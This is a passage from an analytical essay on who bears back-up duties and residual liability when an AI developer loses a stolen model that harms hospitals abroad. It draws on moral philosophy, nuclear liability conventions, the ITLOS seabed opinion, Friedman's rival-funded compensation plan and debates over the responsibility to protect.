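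Miller's conclusion seems harsh at the pond, as his critics have pointed out. Anja Karnein's *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) replies that there is a duty to take up the slack. Fairness is a matter between the people who ought to help. The remaining adult has a legitimate complaint against the one who left, but that is no reason to let the child drown. Zofia Stemplowska also defended a duty to do more than one's fair share in a 2016 article. A strong argument for their view is that an adult who was alone from the start would have had to save both children, and it would be odd if the arrival of a second adult who did nothing weakened one child's claim.

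Henry Shue's account of rights explains why there should be a second line of duties. In *Basic Rights* (1980), he argued that every basic right involves duties to avoid depriving people, to protect them from deprivation, and to aid them if they are deprived anyway. The duty to aid covers victims of others' failure to perform the first two duties. Shue later wrote of back-up duties for cases in which those with the primary responsibility default. A right is worth little if it disappears when the first responsible party fails, because that is when people need it. This argument shows that someone must have the back-up duty, but further argument is needed to show that R has it.

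#### Has R done its fair share?

Miller's argument protects only those who have done their part, and R may not have. R helped to create the race in which D neglected its security. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI leaders that progress may have to slow but that no company can slow down alone. A company that says competition stops it from slowing down can hardly deny that it puts pressure on others by competing.

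R can answer that it broke no rule by competing. A bakery that sells cheaper bread is not to blame if the bakery across the street stops cleaning its ovens. This is a good defence against the claim that R caused the theft, but a weaker one against the claim that R owes some help. For Shue, the duty to protect people includes designing institutions that do not give others strong incentives to harm them. A leading developer has some influence over how its industry competes, and R's share of the responsibility is larger if it lobbied against security rules that would have bound everyone. Miller's defence is much more plausible if R kept its own models safe, supported such rules and shared its warnings.

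That defence is also weaker here because only R, with its detector, can find the copies. At the pond, either adult could save either child, so it made sense to divide the work equally. If everyone with a responsibility to C's patients met to divide the work fairly, they would surely ask R to do the detecting and the others to pay, disconnect servers and look after patients. Using the detector would then be R's fair share. R would not be taking up anyone's slack, and Miller's argument gives it no reason to refuse.

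The disagreement returns if the work goes on for months. Suppose R finds the copies in B, the thieves move them to another country, and R finds them again. After six months, R has diverted dozens of engineers from its own work, D has stopped returning calls, and the governments that promised to pay have not paid. Miller would let R say it has done its part. On Karnein's view, R should continue while lives depend on it and pursue the others for the money. Any reasonable view would let R stop once the burden became too great, but a rich company whose alternative is to let patients die should bear a very heavy burden before it stops.

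Miller's side still has a good practical argument. If the competent company always has to clean up, D has less reason to guard its models, and the next company in R's position has less reason to build a detector. The answer to the first problem is to make D pay for the rescue. The second is harder to solve, but R should at least be able to recover its costs, and perhaps earn something on top, because companies will eventually stop preparing if they are penalized for it.

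R also has a legitimate interest in how it helps. Sharing the detector may reveal trade secrets, and if the thieves got a copy, they could keep changing the stolen model until the detector no longer recognized it. R may therefore prefer to run the detector itself and send the results to C and B. That would satisfy any reasonable duty to help, as long as R did it quickly.

An English shipping case suggests a sensible limit on R asking for money before it helps. Around 1901, two sailing ships, the *Port Caledonia* and the *Anna*, were in danger of colliding, and the master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed because he had no choice. In 1903 the court set the bargain aside and awarded the tug £200, a fair price for the work. Similarly, R could reasonably start the search at once and leave the bill until the hospitals are safe.

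## Who pays when the responsible developer cannot

A party can have a duty to compensate people without having a duty to protect them. A fire insurer has to compensate a family whose house burns down, but it doesn't have to send anyone to put out the fire. A law could make R pay part of the compensation for the patients in C even if R has no legal duty to rescue them. R would then have a *residual liability*, an obligation to pay the damages that the party first liable cannot pay.

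Suppose the copies have done $300 billion of damage and a court holds D liable for all of it, but D can raise only $60 billion. The remaining $240 billion falls on C's patients, hospitals and taxpayers unless somebody else has to pay.

### A company can lose only what it owns

A defendant that cannot pay the damages it owes is *judgment-proof*. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that every AI company would be judgment-proof after a large enough catastrophe. For scale, he cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

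The victims' loss is the obvious problem. A less obvious one is that D has too little reason to be careful beforehand. If D has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing the $300 billion disaster, the expected damage is $3 billion a year, and a security measure that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would be well worth buying. But D can't lose more than its $60 billion, so its own expected loss is only $600 million a year. D saves money by leaving the risk in place. (D's managers may still buy the measure because they have a conscience or fear prison.)

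Even $60 billion may be optimistic, because much of an AI company's value depends on profits investors expect later, and those expectations could vanish the day the attack becomes public.

Compulsory insurance would add to the money available, and an insurer would want to inspect D's security before selling a policy. But insurance is not a substitute for liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) pointed out in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. If D owes nothing for the harm it causes, its insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to charge a careless developer more.

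### Whether the home state must cover the gap

The closest international ruling suggests that A would not have to pay, although A is the obvious party to ask next. The ruling concerns deep-seabed mining beyond national waters, which a company may do only with a state's sponsorship. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 inhabitants, wanted to sponsor a mining company but worried that an accident could cost more than it could afford. At Nauru's suggestion, the International Seabed Authority, which oversees this mining, asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what sponsoring states owe.

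Governments disagreed over whether a state that sponsors a seabed mining company should pay for damage the company cannot cover, even if the state did nothing wrong. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) rejected this residual liability in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). Under its opinion, the company pays for its own failures, and the state pays only if it neglected its own duties and that neglect caused damage.

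The Chamber acknowledged that this could leave victims without full compensation. A careful state's contractor might run out of money, or a state's carelessness might have had no effect on the accident. The Chamber said customary law does not fill this gap either, and suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund. The Authority's later draft rules for commercial mining included one.

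By this reasoning, A owes C's patients nothing if it supervised D diligently, even though $240 billion is unpaid. It also owes them nothing if it was careless but the thieves would have succeeded anyway.

The Chamber was interpreting the Law of the Sea Convention, so its opinion does not apply directly to AI. But the comparison is discouraging for C. A sponsoring state has formally vouched for its contractor, and A may not have done as much for D, yet the Chamber still would not make the state pay its contractor's debts. The Chamber did say that the law of liability could develop further.

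A could reduce the gap in advance by refusing to let D train its most capable models until D showed that it could pay for an accident. The Chamber similarly noted that sponsoring states may need laws about their contractors' financial viability.

The International Law Commission's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) would set a higher standard for A. Their preamble recognises that accidents can happen even when a state has met its duty of prevention, which is the situation the Chamber later left unresolved. States should ensure that victims of hazardous activities receive prompt and adequate compensation by making the operator liable without proof of fault, requiring it to carry insurance or other financial security and, where appropriate, setting up industry-wide funds. If the money is still insufficient, the state where the activity took place should ensure that more is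 available.

This is close to a residual liability for A, but it is only a recommendation. A could follow it without spending its own money, for example by charging the industry. The Commission meant the principles to cover the same activities as its 2001 articles on prevention, so the doubt about whether those articles cover harm done by software applies to the principles too. Five years after the Commission finished the principles, the Seabed Disputes Chamber observed that the Commission's work had not yet produced rules making states liable for lawful acts.

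### How European states share the cost of a nuclear accident

Many European governments have accepted a binding duty to help pay for nuclear accidents. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Brussels Convention of 1963, which supplements it, the operator of the installation is liable even if it was not at fault, and it pays first. The state where the installation is located pays next, and then all the member states pay together.

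The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Brussels Convention Supplementary to the Paris Convention* (2022) gives the current amounts. The table applies them to an accident that causes €2 billion in damage, assuming the operator's country has chosen the lowest permitted amount for the first layer.

| Who pays | Damage covered | Share of a €2 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, usually through insurance | The first €700 million | €700 million |
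| The state where the installation is | From €700 million to €1.2 billion | €500 million |
| All the member states | From €1.2 billion to €1.5 billion | €300 million |
| Nobody, under the conventions | Above €1.5 billion | €500 million unpaid |

A country may require its operators to cover more. If they must cover the first €1.2 billion, the state no longer pays a layer of its own. Some countries set no limit on the operator's liability, so victims there can pursue the operator for the last €500 million if it has any money left. Otherwise, the country whose courts hear the case may set fair rules for dividing the €1.5 billion, but those rules cannot favour victims of a particular nationality. If every victim received the same proportion, each would get 75 cents for every euro lost.

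Each member state's share of the third layer depends 35 per cent on its part of the members' total economic output and 65 per cent on its part of their total reactor power. A country with 40 per cent of the output and 60 per cent of the reactor power would pay 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 60 = 53 per cent, or €159 million of the €300 million. A country with 5 per cent of the output and no reactors would pay 1.75 per cent, about €5 million.

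The third layer is a true residual duty, though only to pay. Once the damage passes €1.2 billion, a member state that had nothing to do with the accident owes its contribution, and the victims don't have to show that the first state was negligent. This threshold is a much clearer test than whether a state has "manifestly failed".

The states are bound because they agreed to be, and the treaty mainly benefits victims in member states. C's patients would need C to have joined a similar treaty before the attack. The amounts are also small. Media reports put the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster above $90 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Governments are slow to improve these arrangements. They agreed on the current amounts in 2004, but these took effect only on 1 January 2022, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Protocol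 to Amend the Brussels Supplementary Convention on Third Party Liability*.

### Friedman's plan to charge the rivals

Friedman, an American law student, proposes that if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, all the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest between them.

When an American insurer becomes insolvent, its customers can turn to an insurance guaranty association in their state, which pays their claims within limits and collects the money from the other insurers. Friedman's proposal follows this arrangement and would divide the bill among AI companies by riskiness. He suggests estimating a company's riskiness with a formula that includes its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank deposits, similarly uses formulas to decide how much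 each bank contributes.

Suppose D has three rivals, R, S and T, with riskiness weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. D pays its $60 billion, which leaves $240 billion. R owes half of that, $120 billion, while S owes $72 billion and T owes $48 billion.

Suppose a rival, S, can pay only $30 billion of its $72 billion share. The law could leave the victims to bear the $42 billion shortfall, so that they receive $258 billion of their $300 billion. Or it could divide the shortfall between R and T in proportion to their weights, 5 to 2. R would then pay another $30 billion and T another $12 billion.

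| Rival | Weight | First bill | Payment after S defaults, if R and T cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.5 | $120 billion | $150 billion |
| S | 0.3 | $72 billion | $30 billion |
| T | 0.2 | $48 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | 1.0 | $240 billion | $240 billion |

Charging R and T again protects the victims but can start a chain of defaults. If T has only $50 billion, R must pay $10 billion more. Insurance guaranty associations face the same danger, so their rules generally cap each insurer's annual payments and let financially weak insurers defer them. A statute for AI would need a similar rule, and someone would have to bear the delay in payment.

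The companies are also likely to run short of money at the same time. Investors frightened by D's disaster might abandon its rivals too, and the flaw that let D's model escape might exist in R's. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that legal and technology experts at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October said AI risks would be hard to insure partly because different companies' systems may share vulnerabilities.

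#### Rivals as watchdogs

Friedman cares as much about prevention as compensation. Companies that may have to pay for each other's disasters have a reason to watch each other, which is why a shorter account of the plan is titled *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*.

Developers could insure themselves through a jointly owned insurer, as many large American law firms do, and give better cover to members that meet higher safety standards. They could also agree to outside audits. Friedman expects developers to share more tools that detect and restrain dangerous behaviour in models. A company earns little from such a tool if competitors can copy it, but sharing becomes worthwhile if a competitor's accident could cost the company billions. He thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful under competition law, but he would add an explicit exemption to the statute to remove doubt.

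The plan could also give R a strong reason to help during the attack, even though it only requires R to pay. Once D has run out of money, R owes half of any further damage. If the copies are doing $2 billion of damage a day, each day that R keeps its detector to itself costs it $1 billion.

It is less certain that the companies would monitor each other effectively before an accident. R can't inspect D's security on its own authority, and if R pays for an investigation that makes D safer, S and T receive half the financial benefit. A joint insurer would help with both problems, since it could demand inspections and spread their cost among the companies. Without some such arrangement, R might just set money aside for an accident instead of trying to prevent one.

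#### Moral hazard and the exhaustion threshold

People tend to take bigger risks when someone else will bear part of the loss, which economists call *moral hazard*. D might become more careless if it knew that R, S and T would pay for its disasters.

Friedman's simplest answer is an *exhaustion threshold*. The rivals pay nothing until D has paid everything it can, so D cannot use their money to protect its own. In the example, D loses $60 billion with or without the scheme, so its financial incentives are no worse, though they improve only if its rivals put pressure on it. The scheme mainly shifts the burden of the other $240 billion from the victims to companies that have some chance of influencing D. Friedman sees an advantage in any moral hazard that remains, because companies that fear a rival's recklessness have more reason to watch it.

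He doubts, however, that bankrupting D is always wise. A company close to an important safety discovery might be worth saving, and if it failed, its staff and technology could end up with less scrupulous owners. In the invented case, there is another reason to keep D in business, because its engineers know the stolen model best and it would be foolish to force them out during the search.

The statute could instead set the trigger at a fixed sum or at a percentage of what D can afford, or let a public authority decide. If D had to pay only half its $60 billion before the others contributed, they would owe $270 billion, split into $135 billion, $81 billion and $54 billion. To keep D careful, Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans that D must repay over time, or denying D government grants. Loans seem better, since they keep D working without cancelling its debt.

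### The American nuclear pool

American law already makes nuclear companies pay for each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators must carry $500 million of liability insurance for each power plant site. If an accident does more damage than that, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme owe up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Together the two layers provide about $15.5 billion, and a 5 per cent surcharge on the reactor payments could raise the total to about $16.3 billion.

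Price-Anderson charges the same maximum for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one, so it gives operators less reason to improve than Friedman's plan does. But each operator knows the most it can owe. Friedman's plan has no such limit in its basic form, so R could receive a $120 billion bill without having made any mistake.

Price-Anderson also spreads the payments out. An operator pays no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so paying the full $158 million would take more than six years. This helps the paying companies survive, although the Congressional Research Service notes that it could delay compensation. If R paid its $120 billion at the same pace, it would owe about $19 billion a year.

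Once the pool is empty, Congress decides whether to give victims more money. Critics therefore call the limit a subsidy that protects the industry from the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how quickly insurers can pay. They had money available by the time the state's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, who returned several thousand unspent dollars at the insurers' request. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. However, no American nuclear accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance, so nobody knows how smoothly operators would pay for a competitor's disaster.

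### Objections to charging the industry

C's patients are even less responsible for D's carelessness than R is, and they would bear the loss if R did not pay. That is a reason to make R pay, even though many people will think it unfair. R also profits from an industry that can cause disasters of this size, and membership of a compensation pool could be a condition of working in it, as insurers and nuclear operators already accept.

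The argument justifies some contribution from R, but it does not show that $120 billion is the right amount. The inputs Friedman suggests for the formula mostly measure company size, so R could reduce its bill more by shrinking than by improving its security. A fairer formula would include the results of security inspections, and a ceiling on contributions like Price-Anderson's would keep one company's mistake from bankrupting a careful competitor.

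The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states from a group that campaigns on AI risk, would avoid most of the unfairness. It makes developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. If several developers contributed to the model or enabled the deployment that did the damage, a victim could recover everything from any one of them, and that company could then claim a share from the others. A rival that contributed nothing would owe nothing. (The bill also declares that an AI model is not a legal person, so nobody could pass the bill to the model.)

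This is fairer to R but less useful to the victims. If D built its model alone, the bill gives them a strong claim to D's $60 billion but leaves them with no one to claim the other $240 billion from.

Foreign companies are harder to include in either scheme. If T is based in a country that refuses to join, a court in A may have no practical way to collect $48 billion from it. A could make contributions a condition of selling AI services in its market, but a developer could leave that market, and A's own companies might threaten to move abroad. The remaining companies would then have to cover the risk created by those that left.

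Developers of open-weight models may earn little from a model after releasing it, so a formula based heavily on revenue would treat them as safe even though they can't recall the weights. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold them liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. That rule allocates blame sensibly, but a small developer with no money still couldn't pay the damages.

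The most serious objection is that compensation cannot undo deaths. Ramakrishnan considers tort liability inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects harmful, and argues that governments or independent experts need the power to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. Friedman's plan can't replace such regulation. It relies on courts finding developers liable, which would be impossible after human extinction, and the prospect of paying only influences companies that expect to survive the disaster. In a $16 trillion disaster, the whole industry would be judgment-proof, and R would again have no financial reason to prevent the last trillion dollars of damage.

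Still, money can protect people if it arrives early enough. C could use emergency payments to replace damaged equipment, move patients and pay R for the search. For that purpose, a fund that holds cash before an attack is much better than a right to collect from three companies afterwards. Friedman's rivals could create such a fund through their joint insurer, but the law would have to let the fund pay before a court decided who was to blame.

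### Victims in other countries

Lawsuits are a poor remedy for C's patients in any case, because the patients may need to sue in A, under unfamiliar law, with evidence that D controls. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) therefore looks to existing international schemes for ways to compensate people harmed by AI from another country.

Tran suggests combining liability without proof of fault, shared compensation funds, and a rule that directs claims to one responsible party. Private insurers could pay first, as in the nuclear conventions, backed by national funds and, as a last resort, by cooperation between states. Tran does not design the institutions or set contributions, and thinks it is difficult to agree on a binding system while countries are competing to lead in AI.

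One precedent is the no-fault compensation for serious injuries from COVID-19 vaccines supplied through the international COVAX programme. Injured people could apply without proving that the manufacturer was at fault, even in countries with weak courts or insurance markets. The same approach would help C's patients, because they would have to show only that the copies had injured them.

Tran recognises that public money is harder to justify for AI. Vaccines protected whole populations, whereas AI companies mostly build models for profit. If taxpayers cover the losses, the companies keep the profits and may take greater risks. The objection is weaker where a government helps create the danger. Under American nuclear law, for example, the federal government ultimately pays for accidents caused by contractors that run Department of Energy facilities, up to $16.6 billion per accident. If A's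 government had commissioned the model that D lost, it would be reasonable to ask A to pay before R. In other cases, A could pay the victims at once and then recover what it could from D.

Directing every claim to one party is simple for a nuclear accident because the reactor's operator is known. With AI, the harm may come from a small company's product built on a large company's model. Tran warns that small businesses, particularly in poorer countries, may be unable to bear such a liability. The invented case is easier because D both trained the model and lost it. If claims were directed to D, the patients would not have to identify the thieves.

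Governments would also argue about their contributions. The Brussels formula could use computing power in place of reactor power, so that countries with large data centres paid most. A reactor's risk stays where the reactor is, but D might be based in A and train its models in another country. The treaty would have to specify whether that computing power counted towards A's contribution or the other country's.

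Suppliers could also be required to contribute, which would finally give E's companies a defined obligation. The United States belongs to a separate nuclear treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, under which member states add money when national schemes fall short. A 2007 American law requires companies that supply nuclear equipment and services to pay the country's contribution. An AI treaty could similarly charge chip makers and cloud companies, whether or not they had influence over D. Working out the details can take years, however, and in February 2025 the Department of Energy was still working on the formula for dividing the American contribution among suppliers.

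## Whether a body without legal personality can hold a duty

People who want someone to step in when an AI developer fails may turn to a coalition of governments, an industry forum or even AI systems, all of which have doubtful legal standing. The responsibility to protect raises a similar problem because it gives its back-up duty to the "international community". A compensation fund needs identifiable contributors that can pay, and the international community is not one. International law imposes duties on rebel armies without treating them as full legal persons, so the usual objection that a body without legal personality cannot have duties is too simple. Legal personality also does not guarantee the ability to act, since even a river can be a legal person.

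### How the United Nations became a person

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in a particular legal system. Adults and registered companies have it. A dog does not, so anyone it bites has to sue the owner. A body can have legal personality in one system but not in another.

The leading international case is *Reparation for Injuries*, a 1949 opinion of the International Court of Justice. In September 1948, members of Lehi, a Zionist militant group, shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. The UN wanted compensation, but its Charter did not say whether the organisation could bring a claim against a government. The General Assembly asked the Court, which answered that the UN could.

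Governments had given the UN the job of keeping the peace, making agreements with its members and sending people on dangerous missions. It could not do these things without rights and duties of its own, so the Court concluded that its founders must have meant it to be an international person. This did not make the UN a state or give it the same rights as one. The Court said that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike, and that their nature depends on the needs of the community. It added that 50 states, the vast majority of the international community at the time, could create an organisation whose personality even non-members had to accept. This mattered because Israel, which paid compensation in 1950, had not yet joined.

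The standard definition of an international person is a body that can have international rights and duties. This is circular, because whether a body can have them depends on whether it is an international person. James Crawford acknowledged the problem in a leading English textbook. The International Court of Justice avoided it by looking first at what governments wanted the UN to do. So the international community's lack of legal personality is a weak argument against its having a duty, since it may only mean that governments have not yet given it any duties.

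Legal personality does not enable a body to act on its own either. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, with duties and liabilities as well as rights. Two people act for the river, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in it. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years nonhuman persons, including Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols and Islamic endowments, have worked through human officeholders whom legal authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace.

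### What a protective duty requires

The objection is stronger if it concerns what the body can do rather than whether it has legal personality. A duty to protect people requires its holder to do something, so the holder must be able to know about the duty and the danger, act on that knowledge, and answer for a failure. Otherwise a warning may reach nobody, an appeal may have no effect, and the victims may have no one to hold responsible.

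The political theorist Toni Erskine has worked out what this means for organisations. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, lists five features that allow a group to hold moral duties:

- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities
- a procedure for making and reviewing decisions, which can commit the group to something that some or all members do not favour
- a way of carrying out those decisions
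- continuity over time
- a conception of itself as a unit

On Erskine's account, most states, multinational companies and non-governmental organisations can hold duties. Intergovernmental organisations only sometimes can, because their commitment to members' sovereignty can prevent them from acting as a unit. Erskine also distinguishes being able to hold duties in general from being able to perform a particular one. A small state with a working government and no AI specialists has many duties, but it can hardly have a duty to trace the copies of D's model by itself.

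Her list is about moral duties, and the law can be less strict, especially about what it means to answer for a failure. Nasu (2011), in *The UN Security Council's Responsibility and the "Responsibility to Protect"*, draws on the legal scholar Peter Cane's point that the law is as much about setting out people's responsibilities as about holding them to account afterwards. A sea captain, for example, is responsible for the ship's safety throughout the voyage, not just after a wreck. So a duty can exist without a court to punish its breach, but someone must still be able to tell whether it was carried out.

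### Whether the international community can act

Nasu doubts that "international community" refers to an agent. The phrase may be a rhetorical name for all states collectively, which adds nothing to a legal argument. It may also refer to a society with responsibilities distinct from those of its members, or serve as a basis for justifying new principles.

In the 2005 agreement on the responsibility to protect, governments said that the international community would act *through* the United Nations, which suggests that the two are different. Nasu offers two possible explanations. The community may be only imagined and need an institution to give it form, or governments may have deliberately made the UN its agent so that no regional organisation, coalition or single state could claim to act in its name.

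The phrase "international community" appeals partly because it is vague, according to Tams (2018) in *The 'International Community' as a Legal Notion*. Kofi Annan insisted in 1999 that the international community exists and "has an address". Georg Schwarzenberger, an earlier scholar of international law, disliked the phrase so much that he interrupted students who used it and made them say "international society". A society is usually said to need only useful bargains between its members, while a community also needs some shared values. Tams considers the difference a matter of degree.

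A group cannot act just because its members share values. Everyone in a village may agree that somebody should repair the bridge, but it will stay broken until someone calls a meeting.

If the international community acts through the UN, the duty would at least fall on a legal person that can receive warnings and make decisions. Pellet and Peters disagree, however, about whether the UN is obliged to act. Legal personality also does not guarantee that the UN will be held accountable for its failures. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and about 10,000 people died in the epidemic. When victims sued in the United States, the courts dismissed the case because the UN has immunity.

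If the international community is something other than the UN, the International Court of Justice offers little evidence that it can hold duties. Hernández, in *A Reluctant Guardian*, finds that the Court uses the term cautiously and sparingly, and suggests that for now it may be a legal fiction without legal effect. The *Reparation* opinion fits this view. The Court relied on the *members* of the international community to explain how the UN became a legal person, but did not say that the community itself could bring a claim or owe anything.

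#### No standard and no allocation

Nobody has said exactly what the international community must do to meet its responsibility. Nasu concludes that without a clear standard of conduct, a lawyer cannot assess whether the community has failed. Even an organisation with a written mandate is hard to judge. When the International Law Commission was drafting rules on the responsibility of international organisations, the International Monetary Fund asked how anyone could hold an organisation responsible for not fulfilling its mandate when its inaction might result from a lawful decision under its own rules.

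The same could happen after an AI emergency. If one permanent member vetoed help for C, the Security Council would still have followed its procedure, and it would be hard to identify any rule it had broken.

Nasu also uses David Miller's distinction between responsibility for what we have done and *remedial* responsibility, the responsibility to help people in need. The international community's responsibility is remedial and falls on everyone, so probably no one will act until somebody allocates it. Louise Arbour, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has suggested allocating it by influence, proximity and information, criteria she drew from the Srebrenica judgment.

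For a lost AI model, Arbour's factors identify sensible candidates, but all of them are individual states with their own governments. A can obtain information about D, B is closest to the servers, and E has influence over D. Once these states have their tasks, a separate body called the international community has nothing left to do.

#### Cunliffe's charge

In *Dangerous duties*, Cunliffe (2010) argues that a duty with no named holder makes power less accountable. Arbour had hoped that replacing a "right" to intervene with a duty would stop powerful states from helping only when it suited them. Cunliffe replies that the responsibility to protect is an *imperfect* duty, one that belongs to no particular agent, because no version of it identifies one. He relies on what Kok-Chor Tan calls the agency condition, that people can claim a duty effectively only if there is a specific agent they can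 turn to.

Powerful states therefore still choose when to act, but they can now claim to be performing a duty on behalf of humanity. Under the old rule, a state that intervened had to justify itself, whereas Cunliffe thinks the new doctrine makes the target explain why others should leave it alone. Arbour would also give heavier duties to more powerful states, which Cunliffe thinks comes close to saying that might makes right.

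*From ISIS to ICISS* (Cunliffe 2016) argues that the responsibility to protect doctrine can weaken democratic control in the intervening country too. During the 2011 intervention in Libya, President Barack Obama claimed that he did not need to ask Congress to approve American air operations because the UN had authorised them, and some constitutional experts argued that he had exceeded his powers.

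Something similar could happen with AI. E could break into B's data centre, stop the copies, keep the model weights for its own companies and tell its parliament that it had acted for the international community. Nobody would have appointed E to do this, so nobody could dismiss it for doing it badly.

Cunliffe is right that an unassigned duty gives powerful states a good excuse while obliging them to do very little. His own remedy, a strong rule of non-intervention, is less suitable for a lost model. He defends sovereignty because a government should be responsible *to* its own people and not merely *for* them, but B could be fully accountable to its own citizens and still ignore C's hospitals. Naming a holder is not enough either. The members of the Security Council are known, yet no court can make a permanent member justify its veto. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate after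 each veto, where the member that cast it can explain why. This makes the member only weakly accountable, but the international community offers even less accountability.

### Whether the members can carry the duty

One reply to the objection is that "the international community" is shorthand for individual states, each of which holds a share of the duty. States can know, act and be held to account, so the lack of a collective agent no longer matters.

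Dividing a duty among governments works well for money. Under the European nuclear conventions, for example, a formula sets what each government owes. But it is harder to divide the work of rescuing C's patients. The UN's 193 members cannot each find 1/193 of the stolen copies, and many of them could contribute nothing useful to the search. Unless governments have agreed on how to divide the work, each can honestly say that it does not know its share.

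#### A duty to create an agent

The philosopher Stephanie Collins has a better answer for tasks that only an organised group can perform. She argued in a 2013 article, and later in her book *Group Duties* (2019), that a group can have a duty only if it has a procedure for making decisions as a group. If no such group exists, the potential members may each have a duty to take steps towards forming one. Once formed, the group has the duty to act.

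Suppose a cyclist is trapped under a car that no bystander can lift alone. The bystanders have no individual duty to lift it, but each should call the others over and cooperate with whoever takes charge. Similarly, perhaps no government can find and disable every copy of a stolen model by itself, but each could have a duty to help set up an organisation that can.

Collins's proposal gives the duty a proper holder, but forming one takes time. In September 2013 the Security Council required Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Within three weeks, the UN and the international chemical weapons watchdog had set up a joint mission, and the last of Syria's declared chemicals left the country the following June. This was quick for governments but would be far too slow against thieves who can move a model in an afternoon, so states would have to create the organisation before anyone lost a model.

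Collins describes a moral duty. The closest legal rule is the customary duty to cooperate, which the International Court of Justice stressed in its climate opinion. That rule probably does not require governments to set up an AI emergency service.

Virginia Held had reached a related conclusion in her 1970 article *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* In one of her examples, passengers in a subway car watch one man strangle another, although together they could easily stop him. Held thinks we can blame this unorganised group, because any reasonable person would see what to do. In another example, strangers disagree about how to help a man trapped in a collapsed building, and he dies. Held thinks we can blame them for failing to organise themselves well enough to choose a course of action, but not for failing to take a particular one, since the right one was not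 obvious.

An AI emergency could resemble either example. If C publishes the addresses of the attacking servers and asks governments to have them blocked, the required action is fairly obvious. If experts disagree about whether to block the copies at once or watch them to find the thieves, someone has to choose between the two. States also have less of an excuse than Held's strangers, because they already know each other and have had years to prepare.

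#### A duty that the group itself cannot perform

Bill Wringe denies that a group must be an agent to have a duty. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), he distinguishes the *subject* of an obligation, the group that has it, from its *addressees*, the people who must respond to it. Everyone in the world could together be the subject of an obligation, even though they cannot make decisions as a group. Each person would be an addressee and would have to do something suitable towards fulfilling it.

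A family without a head or formal meetings can still have a duty to look after a grandmother. The daughter who lives nearby visits, and the son with a good salary pays for a nurse. If the son loses his job, the others may have to do more, although nobody has told them to. Wringe's account explains this better than one that gives each member a fixed share, because the family's duty stays the same while its members' tasks change. This makes his account attractive for a residual duty, which matters most when someone has dropped out.

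Domestic law already places duties on some bodies without legal personality. In 2008 the English Court of Appeal heard a case about a golf club whose heating oil had leaked into a watercourse. The club had about 900 members but had never incorporated, so it was not a legal person. The court held that prosecutors could charge either the club or its members. Spanish tax law can treat an inheritance as a taxpayer before anyone has accepted it.

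But the golf club had officers who could receive a summons and funds that could pay a fine. If C tried to enforce a duty against the international community, it would find neither. It would have to approach particular states, and each could dispute its part. Wringe may be right that the group has a moral duty, but a useful legal duty would need a list of who does what, and C would then rely on that list.

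#### Coalitions of the willing

A coalition of the willing is a group of states that join forces for a particular operation without creating a permanent organisation. Erskine argued in a 2014 article that the members of such a coalition are moral agents but the coalition itself is not. By working together, the members can do things that none could do alone, and this can give them duties that they would not otherwise have.

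E may be unable to trace the copies alone, for example, but able to do so with the country where R is based and two or three others. If so, E's own limits excuse it only if it has tried to bring the others in. This is a moral argument, and forming such a coalition is more practical than waiting for all 193 UN members. Its weakness is that the coalition dissolves afterwards, so if it has damaged a hospital in B by mistake, B has to work out which member to blame.

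### Armed groups

Armed groups are the strongest counterexample to the claim that duties require legal personality. Common Article 3, which is worded identically in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, applies to civil wars and binds "each Party to the conflict", including the rebels. They may not murder, torture or take hostage people who are not fighting. They must also protect people, including enemies, by collecting and caring for the wounded and sick.

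Rebels did not negotiate the Geneva Conventions and cannot join them. Under the final sentence of Common Article 3, applying the article does not affect the parties' legal status. Governments wanted rebels to have duties without gaining legal recognition, and saw no contradiction in this.

Courts have applied the law of armed conflict to rebel groups. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the law of non-international armed conflict governed the contras' conduct in Nicaragua. In 2004 the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that Common Article 3 bound the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel army, but that this did not by itself give the group international legal personality.

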